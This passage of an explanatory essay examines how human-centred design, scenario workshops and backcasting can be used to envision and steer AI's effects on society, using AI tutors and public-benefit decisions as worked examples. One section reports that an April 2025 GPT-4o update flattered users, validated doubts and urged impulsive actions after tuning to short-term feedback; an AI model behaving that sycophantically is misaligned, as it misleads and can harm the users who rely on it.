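# Human-Centred Design for Envisioning and Steering AI's Effects on Society

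## What human-centred design is and why it is applied to the future of AI

Human-centred design is a way of making things in which designers study the people who will be affected, involve them in the work, test versions with them and revise. It developed alongside computing. Gorichanaz (2024), in *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris*, traces it to the 1960s, when more and more computer users were people who had not built the machines, and to three rules that John Gould and Clayton Lewis published in 1985: studying users and their tasks early, measuring how well users perform, and improving the design through repeated revision. Most human-centred design still concerns software, devices and services.

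Some designers and futures researchers now apply the same habits on a much larger scale, to how a society uses advanced AI. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across a wide range of work, including systems that act on their own. These researchers ask people what future they want, then try to work out what companies and governments would have to do to bring it about. They hope to produce a desirable future, meaning a described state of society that a stated group of people says it wants. Such a description is easy to write but difficult to make precise enough to act on, representative of more people than those who took part, and influential with whoever builds or governs AI.

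### The standard and its cycle

The closest thing to an official definition of human-centred design comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), defines it as an approach to development that "aims to make interactive systems more usable" by focusing on how people use the system and applying findings from ergonomics and usability research. The standard defines usability as how far specified users can reach specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". ISO reviewed the standard in 2025 and left it unchanged.

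ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because a system also affects people who do not use it. It calls them stakeholders, a term that covers anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in the system. It acknowledges that practitioners often use "human-centred" and "user-centred" as synonyms.

Human-centred design cycles through four activities. Suppose a company wants to build an AI maths tutor for fourteen-year-olds. Its designers first study the context of use, which includes who the pupils are, their goals, their equipment and the sort of room they work in. They might write profiles of typical pupils and describe how they do homework now. From this they derive requirements, for example that a pupil who is stuck gets a hint before an answer. Third, they design something to meet the requirements, starting with a rough version, which can be a sketch because ISO accepts one as a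 prototype. Fourth, they evaluate the design with pupils and return to whichever earlier activity needs revising in light of the results. Evaluation continues after release, through field reports, surveys and long-term monitoring.

ISO makes the process iterative because nobody can specify every detail of an interaction at the start. Many needs emerge only during development, when people can look at a possible solution and say what is wrong with it. Most of the method's value comes from this feedback, and applying the method to a larger subject puts that feedback at risk.

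### From a maths tutor to a school system

Now change the brief. A ministry asks how the country's schools should use AI tutors over the next fifteen years.

The first difficulty in applying human-centred design to AI's effects on society is that there is no single user. Pupils use an AI tutor, but it also changes teachers' jobs, some parents may be unable to pay for a better one, employers have to decide what a school certificate is now worth, and children not yet born will live with the results. These groups have conflicting goals. The ISO standard allows for trade-offs between requirements. A manager with a budget can settle them on an ordinary project, but nobody has that role for a whole society.

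The ministry also cannot prototype a country in which every school has tutors. It can and should run a pilot in ten schools, which would show what a school with tutors is like, but effects on teacher recruitment or on the meaning of exam grades may appear only when every school has them. Testing is also slow. A usability session takes an afternoon, but the results of this design will not be clear until the pupils are adults, and by then the colleges may have stopped training maths teachers.

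Also, no single party can approve the design. ISO notes that an organisation that orders a custom-made system can directly influence it during development. But in the school case, the ministry, the tutoring companies, the teaching unions and the parents each control part of the decision, and the next election may replace the minister.

Writers on human-centred AI have seen the need to broaden its scope. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a handbook chapter, proposes a "society-in-the-loop" approach, which brings social values and concerns into every stage of an AI system's life and treats society as a participant in the design. The aim is clear, but somebody still has to decide who speaks for society and what those people should examine in place of a prototype.

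ISO defines a prototype broadly, as any representation of all or part of a system that people can use for analysis, design and evaluation, even if it is "limited in some way". A written account of a school day in 2040 arguably qualifies. However, readers of the account can react only to what its author chose to describe, which may leave out whatever would have annoyed them most, whereas a pupil who tries a mock-up reacts to the mock-up directly.

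### Short-term wants and the humanity-centred reply

A second doubt is about what human-centred design does well, even where it is normally used. Critics whom Gorichanaz cites complain that it makes products for the marketplace and serves short-term desires at the expense of meaning, connection and the long-term human future. They also say it treats innovation as progress in itself, which weakens any motive to change the system around the product. Some of ISO's arguments for the method fit this criticism, such as that buyers pay a premium for well-designed products, support costs fall and the brand looks better. But ISO also lists accessibility, less stress and a contribution to sustainability among the benefits.

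A loop of release and feedback can go wrong, as it did at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model that then ran its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to the company having "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI launched it anyway because of good results in A/B tests, which compare how users react to different versions.

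Users influenced the design, but their feedback pushed it in the wrong direction. This counts more against human-centred design that relies only on immediate reactions than against the ISO version, which also includes long-term monitoring. OpenAI could begin to undo the mistake within three days, which would be impossible for a school system that had reorganised itself around a flattering tutor.

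Don Norman, a design theorist who helped popularise human-centred design, accepts much of the criticism. Norman (2023), in *Humanity-Centered versus Human-Centered Design*, writes that the four principles of human-centred design (solve the root problem, focus on people, think in systems, keep testing) "ignore the problems of sustainability, inequity, and bias" and usually favour the immediate issue. Norman's replacement, humanity-centred design, widens the focus from people to all living things and the physical environment, and extends the systems view to damage that appears only years or decades later. It also adds a fifth principle, which is to design with the community and, where possible, support the community's own designs, with professionals as facilitators.

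Gorichanaz likes the intention of designing for all of humanity but thinks the idea is incoherent. It conflicts with Norman's own preference for local solutions, and duties to people in the far future compete with duties to people who are suffering now. The biggest problem is participation. Nobody can reconcile billions of viewpoints into one design, and future people and other species need advocates, who will probably misread them. Anyone who cuts the number of participants to something workable is doing ordinary human-centred design again.

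Gorichanaz traces these problems to a bad habit of treating a design as a map of the future that others then build. The example is Drexel University's 2012 campus plan. Only some of its projects went ahead, and it made no provision for a college that opened in 2013, outgrew its space and moved into an office building. Gorichanaz prefers the plan that the architect Christopher Alexander led for the University of Oregon in the early 1970s. It set out shared patterns for good spaces rather than a map, along with a preference for many small projects, regular checks on where the campus fell short, and a procedure for amending the patterns.

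This objection applies to anyone who wants to describe a good future with AI in detail, because a detailed description is a map. But the evidence for it is thin. Alexander's plan guided useful improvements for some years before the university set it aside for other priorities. Piecemeal growth also assumes that mistakes stay easy to correct, which is reasonable for a university because it can knock down a bad building.

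### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the best-known version of this argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

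*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. A technology's effects are hard to see early on because they depend on how people deploy it, scale it up and rearrange their lives around it. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and users who depend on the technology resist changes to it.

The article also finds that the dilemma has been less severe in practice than its strongest form implies. Regulators were able to clean up car exhaust after millions of polluting cars were on the road because scientists already understood how the chemicals in it behave. According to the article, aviation and nuclear power have good safety records, largely because a limited number of competent organisations run them with layers of built-in safeguards. Control has been hardest when the risk arises through an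 unfamiliar mechanism or depends on how people and institutions respond, or when the technology is diffuse and hard to define.

The effects of general-purpose AI seem hard to foresee and may become hard to control. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early risks entrenching an ineffective measure, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed to harm. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments can still preserve their ability to restrain AI development if they act soon. The spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could each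 take that ability away, and governments may not be able to tell when they have permanently lost it.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that most people who cite the dilemma skip his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, favouring decisions that people can later correct, and limiting how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. Many small units, for example, leave more room to change course than a few huge ones. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma, which are to keep regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence, or to study as early as possible the different futures a technology might lead to. Researchers who ask people to imagine life with advanced AI are taking the second approach. While the technology is still easy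 to change, they can find out which effects people would mind, though they cannot establish which effects it will have.

### Three questions about the future

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform present choices. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) distinguishes predicting the one likely outcome from foresight, which compares several outcomes and includes a discussion of which would be most desirable. The basic unit of foresight is the scenario, a coherent account of one possible future and how it came about.

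People use that word for quite different things. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sorted the uses by what the user wants to know:

- *What will happen?* Predictive scenarios answer this. For the school system, an analyst might project how many pupils will have an AI tutor in 2035 if take-up continues at its present rate.
- *What can happen?* Explorative scenarios answer this. The same analyst might describe one country where tutors become free and excellent, and another where parents turn against them after a scandal.
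- *How can a specific target be reached?* Normative scenarios answer this. A group has said, perhaps, that in 2040 every child should still have a teacher who knows them well, and the work is to find a route from here to there.

Each kind of scenario has two types. FoAM, an arts and futures network, lists them as forecasts and what-if scenarios, external and strategic scenarios, and preserving and transforming scenarios. The last pair matters most for AI. A preserving scenario reaches its target by adjusting present arrangements, while a transforming scenario assumes that those arrangements prevent the target from being reached.

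A desirable future belongs to the third, normative kind because it begins with a judgement of value. Projecting present trends cannot show what people want, and an unlikely future may still be well worth wanting. *Baltic herring for food* (2019), a study of fisheries, notes that explorative scenarios are good at showing the effects of large trends but weak at proposing measures to reach a particular future. Normative scenarios, which IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, calls "target-seeking", start from a clear objective and compare pathways to it. "AI should benefit everyone" is too vague to be such an objective. The definition also doesn't specify whose objective it must be, so a company's sales goal would qualify. One study can combine different kinds of scenario, and an explorative scenario is a sensible way to test whether a plan for a good future would still work after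 a decade of bad conditions.

### The methods and the chain they form

Designers can use several methods in place of the missing prototype. In a scenario workshop, a facilitator helps participants build or criticise scenarios and draw proposals from them. Backcasting starts from a desired future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. In speculative design, designers make objects, images or services from an imagined future to provoke discussion of it. When these belong to a story world, the result is called design fiction. World-building describes a whole future society in consistent detail, including its institutions, technology and daily life.

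To make up for the missing user, researchers can also survey or interview thousands of people, or convene a mini-public, which is a small group chosen to resemble a population. The group learns about an issue and discusses it before giving its view. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) examined OECD data in which the median group had 40 people. Sortition means choosing the participants by lottery, usually with a balance of age, sex, education and similar traits. In the two-stage version that the OECD describes, a public authority invites a very large random sample and then draws the members by lot from those who volunteer.

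There is no substitute for the missing client. Someone with power has to use the result, whether a ministry drafting a rule or a company revising its model specification (the written statement of how its AI models should behave).

The methods form a sequence. Organisers set the question, choose the participants and decide how much say they will have. The participants imagine futures, and the organisers combine and condense the results and pass them to a decision-maker. Later, someone checks what happened. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2023)6* (2023), which sets principles for public deliberation on any subject, calls for most of these steps: a clear mandate that covers follow-up, independent recruitment, an agreed route from recommendations to decisions, and an evaluation with public findings. It also asks decision-makers to explain why if they do not take the results into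 account.

The chain resembles the ISO cycle except at the end. A product team that finds a fault in its tutor can fix it, but the organisers of a workshop or citizens' panel on AI can usually change only how they run the next one, because whoever received the results decides whether to revise the AI.

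## Scenario workshops

The established forms of scenario workshop differ mostly in who writes the scenarios. In Robert Jungk and Norbert Müllert's future workshop, the participants write them, starting from their own complaints. In the Danish Board of Technology's version, the organisers write several scenarios in advance and ask residents, officials, experts and businesspeople to criticise them. In scenario planning, which developed in government agencies and large companies, a team derives four scenarios from two uncertainties.

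### Future workshops

Jungk, Müllert and Rüdiger Lutz developed the future workshop in the 1970s. It suits people with little experience of planning, including children, though it needs careful preparation and a trained moderator. After the moderator explains the rules, the group works through phases of criticism, fantasy and implementation.

Suppose the ministry that is thinking about AI tutors invites twenty pupils and parents. In the criticism phase, they list whatever bothers them, and the moderator writes it where everyone can see. One pupil complains that the tutor reports every mistake to the teacher. In the fantasy phase, the group ignores money and law and imagines a school without that problem. Perhaps each pupil owns the record of their mistakes and decides who may look at it. In the implementation phase, they check whether this could work. A parent points out that a teacher who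 cannot see the mistakes cannot help with them, so the group settles on a record that the teacher can read but the school deletes at the end of term.

The ministry gets a proposal based on a real complaint rather than one an official imagined. But people complain most readily about things they have already experienced, and few pupils or parents have experienced a school that runs on advanced AI. One way to address this is to present them with a scenario of such a school and ask what they would complain about.

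### The Danish scenario workshop

The Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish government founded in 1986, used scenario workshops for urban planning. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) describes the original case, from 1992, when the Board wanted proposals for making towns ecologically sustainable. The project team wrote four accounts of a family's day in 2010, each about two pages long, and arranged them along two axes. One axis ran from change led by the local authority to change led by the market and individual households. The other ran from technical solutions to changes of habit, so a family might save water by installing a programmable tap or by choosing to use less.

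All four futures met Denmark's official targets for saving resources and avoiding pollution, so participants had to discuss how they wanted to live instead of just picking the greenest future.

In one story, a man called Knud Hansen phones his kitchen on the way home, and the freezer passes a ready-made "eco-meal" to the microwave. He often works from home at a computer, which can be lonely. The loneliness is a good detail because it gives readers something to dislike. A short analysis followed each story, with measures such as each person's daily electricity and water use.

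A workshop usually takes two days. In the criticism phase, participants say what is good and bad about the scenarios, judging from their own experience. They may take parts from several scenarios, and the organisers do not ask them to choose one or to say which is most probable. In the vision phase, participants build futures of their own. In the realisation phase, they split into groups by theme, turn the visions into proposals and look for financial, organisational, political and technical obstacles. Everyone then discusses and ranks the proposals, and the final plan names who is responsible for each.

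The 1992 project had two rounds in four towns. First, people with the same role, such as officials or residents, met across towns to compare experiences. Then each town held a workshop that mixed the roles, where participants wrote plans for energy, water and waste. Between 20 and 25 people attended each meeting. The organisers used the results in a national plan for urban ecology, which they presented in January 1993 and the environment ministry partly carried out. Participants said soon afterwards that they had learnt a lot and that the project had improved local dialogue, but nobody monitored the long-term changes in the towns.

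Andersen worked for the Board, so this is partly an organiser's view of its own method, though a frank one. Andersen and Jæger write that a workshop works best when it has a "customer" who needs the results, and that the major challenge is getting politicians to listen. Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation, adds that the method does not suit narrow issues. It also warns that participants can focus too much on one aspect, such as the technology, and neglect its social and political consequences.

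The Danish method also requires that the topic lie within the participants' sphere of action, with decisions still open. This rule causes problems when the topic is AI. A town can decide how to handle its waste water, and a school can decide when pupils may use an AI tutor, but neither can decide how a company trains the model behind the tutor. A local workshop on that question would need someone from the company to take part, or at least to be waiting for the report.

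### The two-axis method

The Danish team used its cross to arrange solutions to an agreed problem, whereas scenario planners use a similar cross for conditions they do not control. Government agencies in the United States and France began planning with scenarios in the 1950s, according to Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, and companies took notice after the oil company Shell coped well with the 1973 oil crisis. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted 23 variations of scenario-building methods in eight categories. The two-axis method is a standard one and easy to learn.

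The ministry first chooses a question and a date: what should it do now about AI in schools, given what 2036 might be like? Next it lists the forces that could matter and sets aside the fairly predictable ones. For example, the fourteen-year-olds of 2036 have already been born, so their number can be about the same in every scenario. From the remaining forces, it picks two uncertainties that matter a great deal and do not simply follow from each other.

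Suppose it picks these:

- Can pupils learn well from an AI tutor with little help from a teacher, or do they mostly use it to get answers?
- Do all pupils have the same tutor, or do families and schools buy the best they can afford?

Crossing the two gives four futures. In *Common Tutor*, every child learns a lot from the same tutor, and the finance minister questions whether the country still needs to train so many teachers. In *Bought Lead*, all tutors teach well, but the expensive ones teach better, and children from richer families are a year ahead by age eleven. In *Free Answers*, every child has the same tutor, but it does their homework for them, so marks rise and employers stop trusting them. In *Hired Humans*, pupils need a teacher beside them to learn anything from the tutor. Schools that can afford this advertise it, while poorer schools make do with the software.

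The ministry would write up each of these scenarios in a page or two, explaining how the country got there. It would then try out policies against them.

| Policy adopted now | Common Tutor | Bought Lead | Free Answers | Hired Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a third fewer teachers | Saves money | Hurts pupils with cheap tutors | Harmful | Harmful, above all in poorer schools |
| Sign a ten-year contract for one national tutor | Useful until a better tutor appears | Narrows the gap, then ties state schools to an old product | Wasteful | Wasteful without more teachers |
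| Ban AI tutors in schools | Harmful | Widens the gap, because richer families buy tutors for home | Useful | Useful in class, but not at home |
| Hold a yearly test without AI, report results by family income, and limit tutor contracts to three years | Confirms at small cost that pupils are learning | Reveals the gap while the state can still buy a better tutor | Reveals that homework marks mean little, and the contracts lapse | Reveals which pupils most need a teacher |

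Only the last policy works in all four futures. It gives the ministry information and keeps it free to change its mind, but it does not close the gap in *Bought Lead* or add any teachers in *Hired Humans*. Policies that work in every scenario are often this modest, and a ministry that wants to do more has to bet on some futures over others. It can at least watch for early signs of which future is coming, such as a growing difference between homework and supervised exam marks.

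The method also obscures whatever is not on the axes. In all four futures, a school certificate still helps people find work in 2036. If advanced AI does most of the work that schools prepare pupils for, that assumption could matter more than either of the chosen uncertainties, and the ministry would need to redraw the cross. The cross also doesn't show which future would be desirable. Some of the four are nicer than others, but nobody has asked the pupils which they want or whether they want something else.

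### Recent workshops on AI

In May 2026, the research cluster SCRIPTS and a science-fiction bookshop held a workshop in Berlin where they asked people directly for a future they would like to live in. *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (SCRIPTS, 2026) describes the workshop. The 17 participants included a doctoral researcher, a company's head of AI and a retired IT specialist. The organisers divided them into three groups and told one to write a dystopia, one a utopia and one something ambivalent, all of which had to be plausible and concrete. Two science-fiction authors and a political scientist helped the groups.

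The dystopia began in a robot doctor's waiting room and ended with Berliners watching an Olympic opening ceremony on giant screens because their city had failed to get the Games. The ambivalent group described one school with a state-run AI for everyone and another where wealthy parents paid for better models, which is close to *Bought Lead*. In the utopia, AI helped pupils learn and freed teachers to focus on ethics, debate and mental health. It also reduced bureaucracy so much that a skate park was built in record time.

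The utopia was probably the hardest scenario to write. *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026) describes how the group listed the AI applications its members would like to see, then imagined an ordinary day in the life of a teenager called Kai. SCRIPTS reports that before they could sketch a good future, they had to change its politics by breaking up monopolies, socialising technology companies' profits and introducing a basic income. These are enormous changes, and the group had about an hour. Hermann, who guided the group, says that everyone was enthusiastic about the result, and that one participant had never before thought so positively about the future. The exercise had a real effect on the people present, but their enthusiasm is little evidence that they would still want Kai's society after hearing from someone who would have to pay for it.

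Participants in a longer workshop on openness in AI reached this kind of conflict. Openness here means how much of an AI system its developers publish, such as the code, the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). For *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) listed 88 people to invite and added 12 whom others had nominated, and 75 people registered. On the first day, participants heard talks and panels. On the second, groups of seven to nine described the world they wanted in ten years, worked out what actions would lead there, and listed the research still missing.

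Participants easily agreed that they wanted a world with shared prosperity, social justice, human connection, democratic control of AI, personal autonomy and a healthy environment. They disagreed about which actions to take. One group wrote both that openness is "compulsory" and that systems should be closed where this protects marginalised communities. One proposal called for a "safe harbor for open developers", meaning legal protection for people who release models, while another would hold developers liable for foreseeable harms. Participants also disagreed about whether publishing more models is enough, or people need training and computing power to use them.

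Smith and colleagues had expected the groups to converge, but they had also decided not to push for consensus because doing so can silence minority views. They treat the remaining conflicts as a finding. This seems right, and it is also a reason to be wary of any workshop that stops at the vision. Everyone can agree that "AI should serve social justice" because the statement does not yet require anyone to give anything up. A company or a legislator could do more with the disagreement over liability, which at least identifies a choice. The workshop cannot show how many people hold each position. More than half of the participants worked in universities and most lived in the United States, and the researchers identified many of the tensions by comparing written proposals afterwards, not from open arguments during the workshop.

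The most elaborate of the recent exercises is a study of AI and democracy by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For *Futures of EU democracy*, Dujardin, Goran and colleagues (2026) started with more than a thousand "signs of new", small pieces of evidence that something might be changing. They kept 62 and grouped them into nine emerging issues, such as the use of AI to run political discussions. Over 80 experts then drew futures wheels in three workshops to explore these issues.

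A futures wheel has an issue at its centre, the issue's direct consequences in a ring around it, their consequences in a second ring, and so on. In the wheel on AI-run political discussions, the experts began with possible effects on trust. People who could not use the tools might withdraw, or the tools might help different groups to understand one another. One branch continued to publicly owned tools that turned thousands of opinions into material for policymakers. Another went from dependence on technology companies to manipulation, and then to greater inequality and social tension. Participants voted for the most and least preferable outcomes of each wheel. To work out what might cause these outcomes, they used fishbone diagrams, which lay out the steps towards an outcome and the forces behind each step.

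The research team built four scenarios, running to 2050, from ideas that recurred across the nine wheels. In the first, citizens decide policy directly with the help of AI. In the second, disillusioned citizens form self-governing communities. In the third, unelected experts take over the executive, and in the fourth, technology companies become something like states. About 50 people then described how decisions would be made in each scenario and how five fictional characters would fare. The team used a generative AI tool to help draft parts of the scenarios and conclusions.

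This approach finds complications that a cross with two axes would miss. In the direct-democracy future, citizens suffer mental overload and may leave their voting to software. Votes on preferable outcomes helped shape the scenarios, but Dujardin and colleagues present the finished versions as extremes meant to raise awareness and do not recommend any of them. The main product for policymakers is a list of seven tensions, such as efficiency against citizens' say in decisions. The European Commission's *Futures of EU democracy* cards set these out for discussion, and one includes the warning that a government with excellent services "can still be democratically poor". This is true, but an official still has to work out what to do about it. When the researchers wrote the report, they were still developing further workshops to draw out advice for particular policies.

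Writing the scenarios is slow, and participants usually leave it to the organisers. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could help participants write them during the workshop. They worked with ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, on the future of recycling. The managers had a table of seven themes, each with two or three possible directions. For example, energy could be abundant, uncertain or scarce. The table allowed 288 combinations, compared with four for a two-axis cross. Each of two groups chose one direction per theme, a facilitator entered the choices into ChatGPT 3.5, and the groups discussed and revised the resulting stories.

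Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that they felt some ownership of the scenarios and that ChatGPT had been useful. Only half thought the scenario they had helped to create was the best picture of the future, which is mildly reassuring because organisers do not want participants to become too attached to their own scenario. The test had no comparison group, so it cannot show that ChatGPT caused these responses. The managers were also not closely involved in the writing, since they listened to a presentation while the facilitator produced the drafts.

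ChatGPT 3.5 happened to present a trend as good news when some of the managers thought it was bad, and this started a useful discussion. The managers might as easily have missed the value judgement. Current models are far more capable and would write a more persuasive story from the same seven choices, which would make an unexamined value judgement harder to spot.

### What scenarios do to people's judgement

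The details that participants add to a scenario often make it feel more likely, even though each one makes it less likely.

Suppose the ministry's hopeful story for 2036 has five steps: Parliament pays for the tutors, the tutors teach well, teachers accept them, poorer pupils use them as much as richer ones, and schools spend the time saved on small classes. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, the chance would be about 11%. Yet the steps seem to support each other, and the full story sounds more believable to listeners than the bare claim that schools will have small classes.

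The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events in it. Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would also occur. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario required an invasion as well as the break.

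Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent some twenty years scoring political experts' predictions, found a related error in scenario exercises. In an experiment that the economist Bryan Caplan recounts in *Mind Wide Open*, Tetlock had experts imagine different futures for Canada, including several ways it might break up. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the outcomes added up to about 100%, as they must. Afterwards, the average total was 158%. Scaling that total back to 100% would reduce a 40% estimate to about 25%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen.

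Tetlock's "foxes", open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, did worst, although they usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory. The hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd stories protected them. In a review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that the inflation of probability estimates grew with the amount of detail and was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, but describes the evidence that accuracy suffered as limited. Still, an AI workshop tends to ask open-minded, knowledgeable people to imagine radical change in vivid detail, which is roughly the worst case for this inflation.

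A later experiment suggests that imagining several futures need not spoil people's judgement if they also learn to check that their probabilities add up. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), a team that included Tetlock, randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training. One module, about 45 minutes long, taught them to imagine more possibilities but also warned them against incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. These forecasters did better over the following months than those without training. A module on probability, which taught people to look at how often similar events had happened before, helped more. The questions mostly ran for a few months, so the result does not show that anyone can forecast schools in 2036.

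Other researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence, which is one of the main reasons consultants give for using them. Phadnis and colleagues report that business students in Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study gave wider ranges for quantities such as market share after working with scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. In a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, the only one of the two with a control group, psychology students became more confident in their forecasts.

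Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found clearer benefits among 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools, although Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated that quality themselves. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, a laboratory study with a business simulation, scenario analysis helped players give up a strategy that had stopped working.

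Phadnis and colleagues asked professional planners, including transport executives and officials, to judge real proposals for American roads, railways and ports over a thirty-year horizon. Each expert read one scenario, discussed it in a group and divided 100 points among the proposals according to how useful they would be in that future. Everyone then heard the results from the other scenarios and looked for investments that were useful in most futures and wasteful in none. In one study 55% of judgements changed, and in another almost 70%. Average confidence hardly changed, going from 0.811 to 0.814 in the second study.

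The direction of the changes matters more. Experts came to favour an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had used, and less if it did badly. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible options, which fits the modest policy that survived the school example. There was no control group, so some of these changes could have come from a day of discussion with colleagues. Even so, the result should worry anyone who shows a group a single scenario and then asks what society ought to do. If the Berlin organisers had asked each group for policy advice, they might have got three different answers from similar people.

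Practitioners reply that this criticism is misplaced because scenarios are not forecasts. The EU Policy Lab's *Democracy under pressure* (2026), which summarises the Joint Research Centre study, calls them structured "what if" stories and recommends testing policies against a range of them. Under the Danish rules, participants likewise should not judge which future is more probable. This is a good reply when scenarios are used to test plans. The ministry could see that a ten-year contract would go badly in *Free Answers* without knowing how likely that scenario was.

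But a ministry with a limited budget cannot prepare equally for everything, and when it decides what to protect against, it is using probabilities, whether or not it writes them down. The reply is even weaker for desirable futures, because people want to know whether a good future is achievable, and a vivid account may mislead them about that. One of Hermann's participants concluded that if something can be imagined, it can also be realised. This is fine as encouragement, but the Canadian experiment shows that imagining a future can make it seem more likely than it is.

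Facilitators could reduce this problem with little extra work by collecting estimates before anyone reads a scenario, requiring the probabilities of rival futures to add up to 100%, and having participants judge a hopeful future one step at a time. For Kai's society, participants would separately estimate the chances of breaking up the monopolies, socialising the profits and introducing the basic income before they read Kai's story.

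## Backcasting from a desirable future

The Berlin group that invented Kai's society had little time to work out how anyone would bring it about. People who do backcasting spend much of their time on that question. They first decide on the future they want, then work backwards step by step, asking who would have to do what, and by when.

John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, proposed "energy backcasting" in 1982 as a method of policy analysis. A forecaster might project growth in electricity use and tell a government how many power stations it would need. If the government built them all, electricity would be plentiful, people would use more of it, and the forecast would come true partly because the government had acted on it. A backcaster would start from the energy system the country wanted, perhaps one that used a third less electricity, and check whether any series of policies could lead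 there and what it would cost. In work from 2003, Robinson treated backcasting as social learning, in which participants work out the goal together instead of receiving it from an analyst.

Köves, Feher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Entangled AI* that other kinds of foresight often assume that people adapt to new technology, while backcasting assumes that they can deliberately create the future they want. Backcasting's assumption is reasonable for an agency planning its own services, but it is a much larger assumption for a workshop planning the future of AI.

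### A plan for 2036

An imaginary country might set a goal that by 2036 no AI system will refuse anyone a public benefit unless that person can quickly reach a human who can reverse the decision.

Most people would agree with this, partly because several of the words are loose. The planners have to describe the goal so that an outsider could tell whether the country had reached it:

- *Refuses* covers cutting, stopping or suspending a payment, as well as turning down a new claim.
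- *AI system* covers any case in which software recommended the refusal, even if an official signed it. Otherwise the agency could meet the goal by having someone click "approve" four hundred times a day.
- *Quickly* means a conversation within two working days and an answer within ten, with existing payments continuing in the meantime.
- *Can reverse* means that the reviewer has the file, the legal authority and enough time, and can restore a payment the same day.

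"No one" is harder to check. Suppose auditors phone 1,000 randomly chosen people whose claims the agency refused, and find that all of them reached a reviewer in time. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the sample size when a sample contains no failures. If the agency refuses 200,000 claims a year, that could be as many as 600 people a year. The agency would also have to log every refusal and every call, and the auditors would have to look for people who gave up.

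Next, the planners compare the goal with the present. In 2026, the agency's software flags claims for refusal, and officials nearly always agree. Claimants can appeal in writing, but an answer takes five months. The agency keeps no record of how often the software is wrong. Its contract with the supplier runs out in 2028.

Then they work backwards, asking at each point what must already be true. To pass an audit in 2036, the agency needs enough reviewers by 2034. The reviewers need legal authority, so parliament has to act before then. Parliament will want to know the cost, which requires a trial, and the trial requires records that the current software does not keep.

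| By | What has to be true | Who has to do it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | An audit of a full year finds that claimants reached a reviewer in time | National audit office | The agency withholds its logs |
| 2034 | Every office has enough trained reviewers | Benefits agency, with money from the finance ministry | The ministry bought the software to save on staff |
| 2031 | Claimants have a legal right to a review, and payments continue until it ends | Parliament | Fear of fraud, or a change of government |
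| 2029 | A trial in two regions shows how many people ask for a review and how many refusals the reviewers reverse | Benefits agency | Managers fear an embarrassing result |
| 2028 | A new software contract requires a log of every recommendation | The agency's buyers and the supplier | Renewing the old contract is easier |
| 2027 | The agency publishes how many claims it refuses and how long appeals take | Benefits agency | Nobody insists on it |

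The contract is the most useful discovery here. If the agency renews it on the old terms for eight years, it will have no proper logs until 2036, and the trial, the law and the audit will all lack evidence. A planner working forwards from 2026 might overlook this and treat the contract as a routine purchase.

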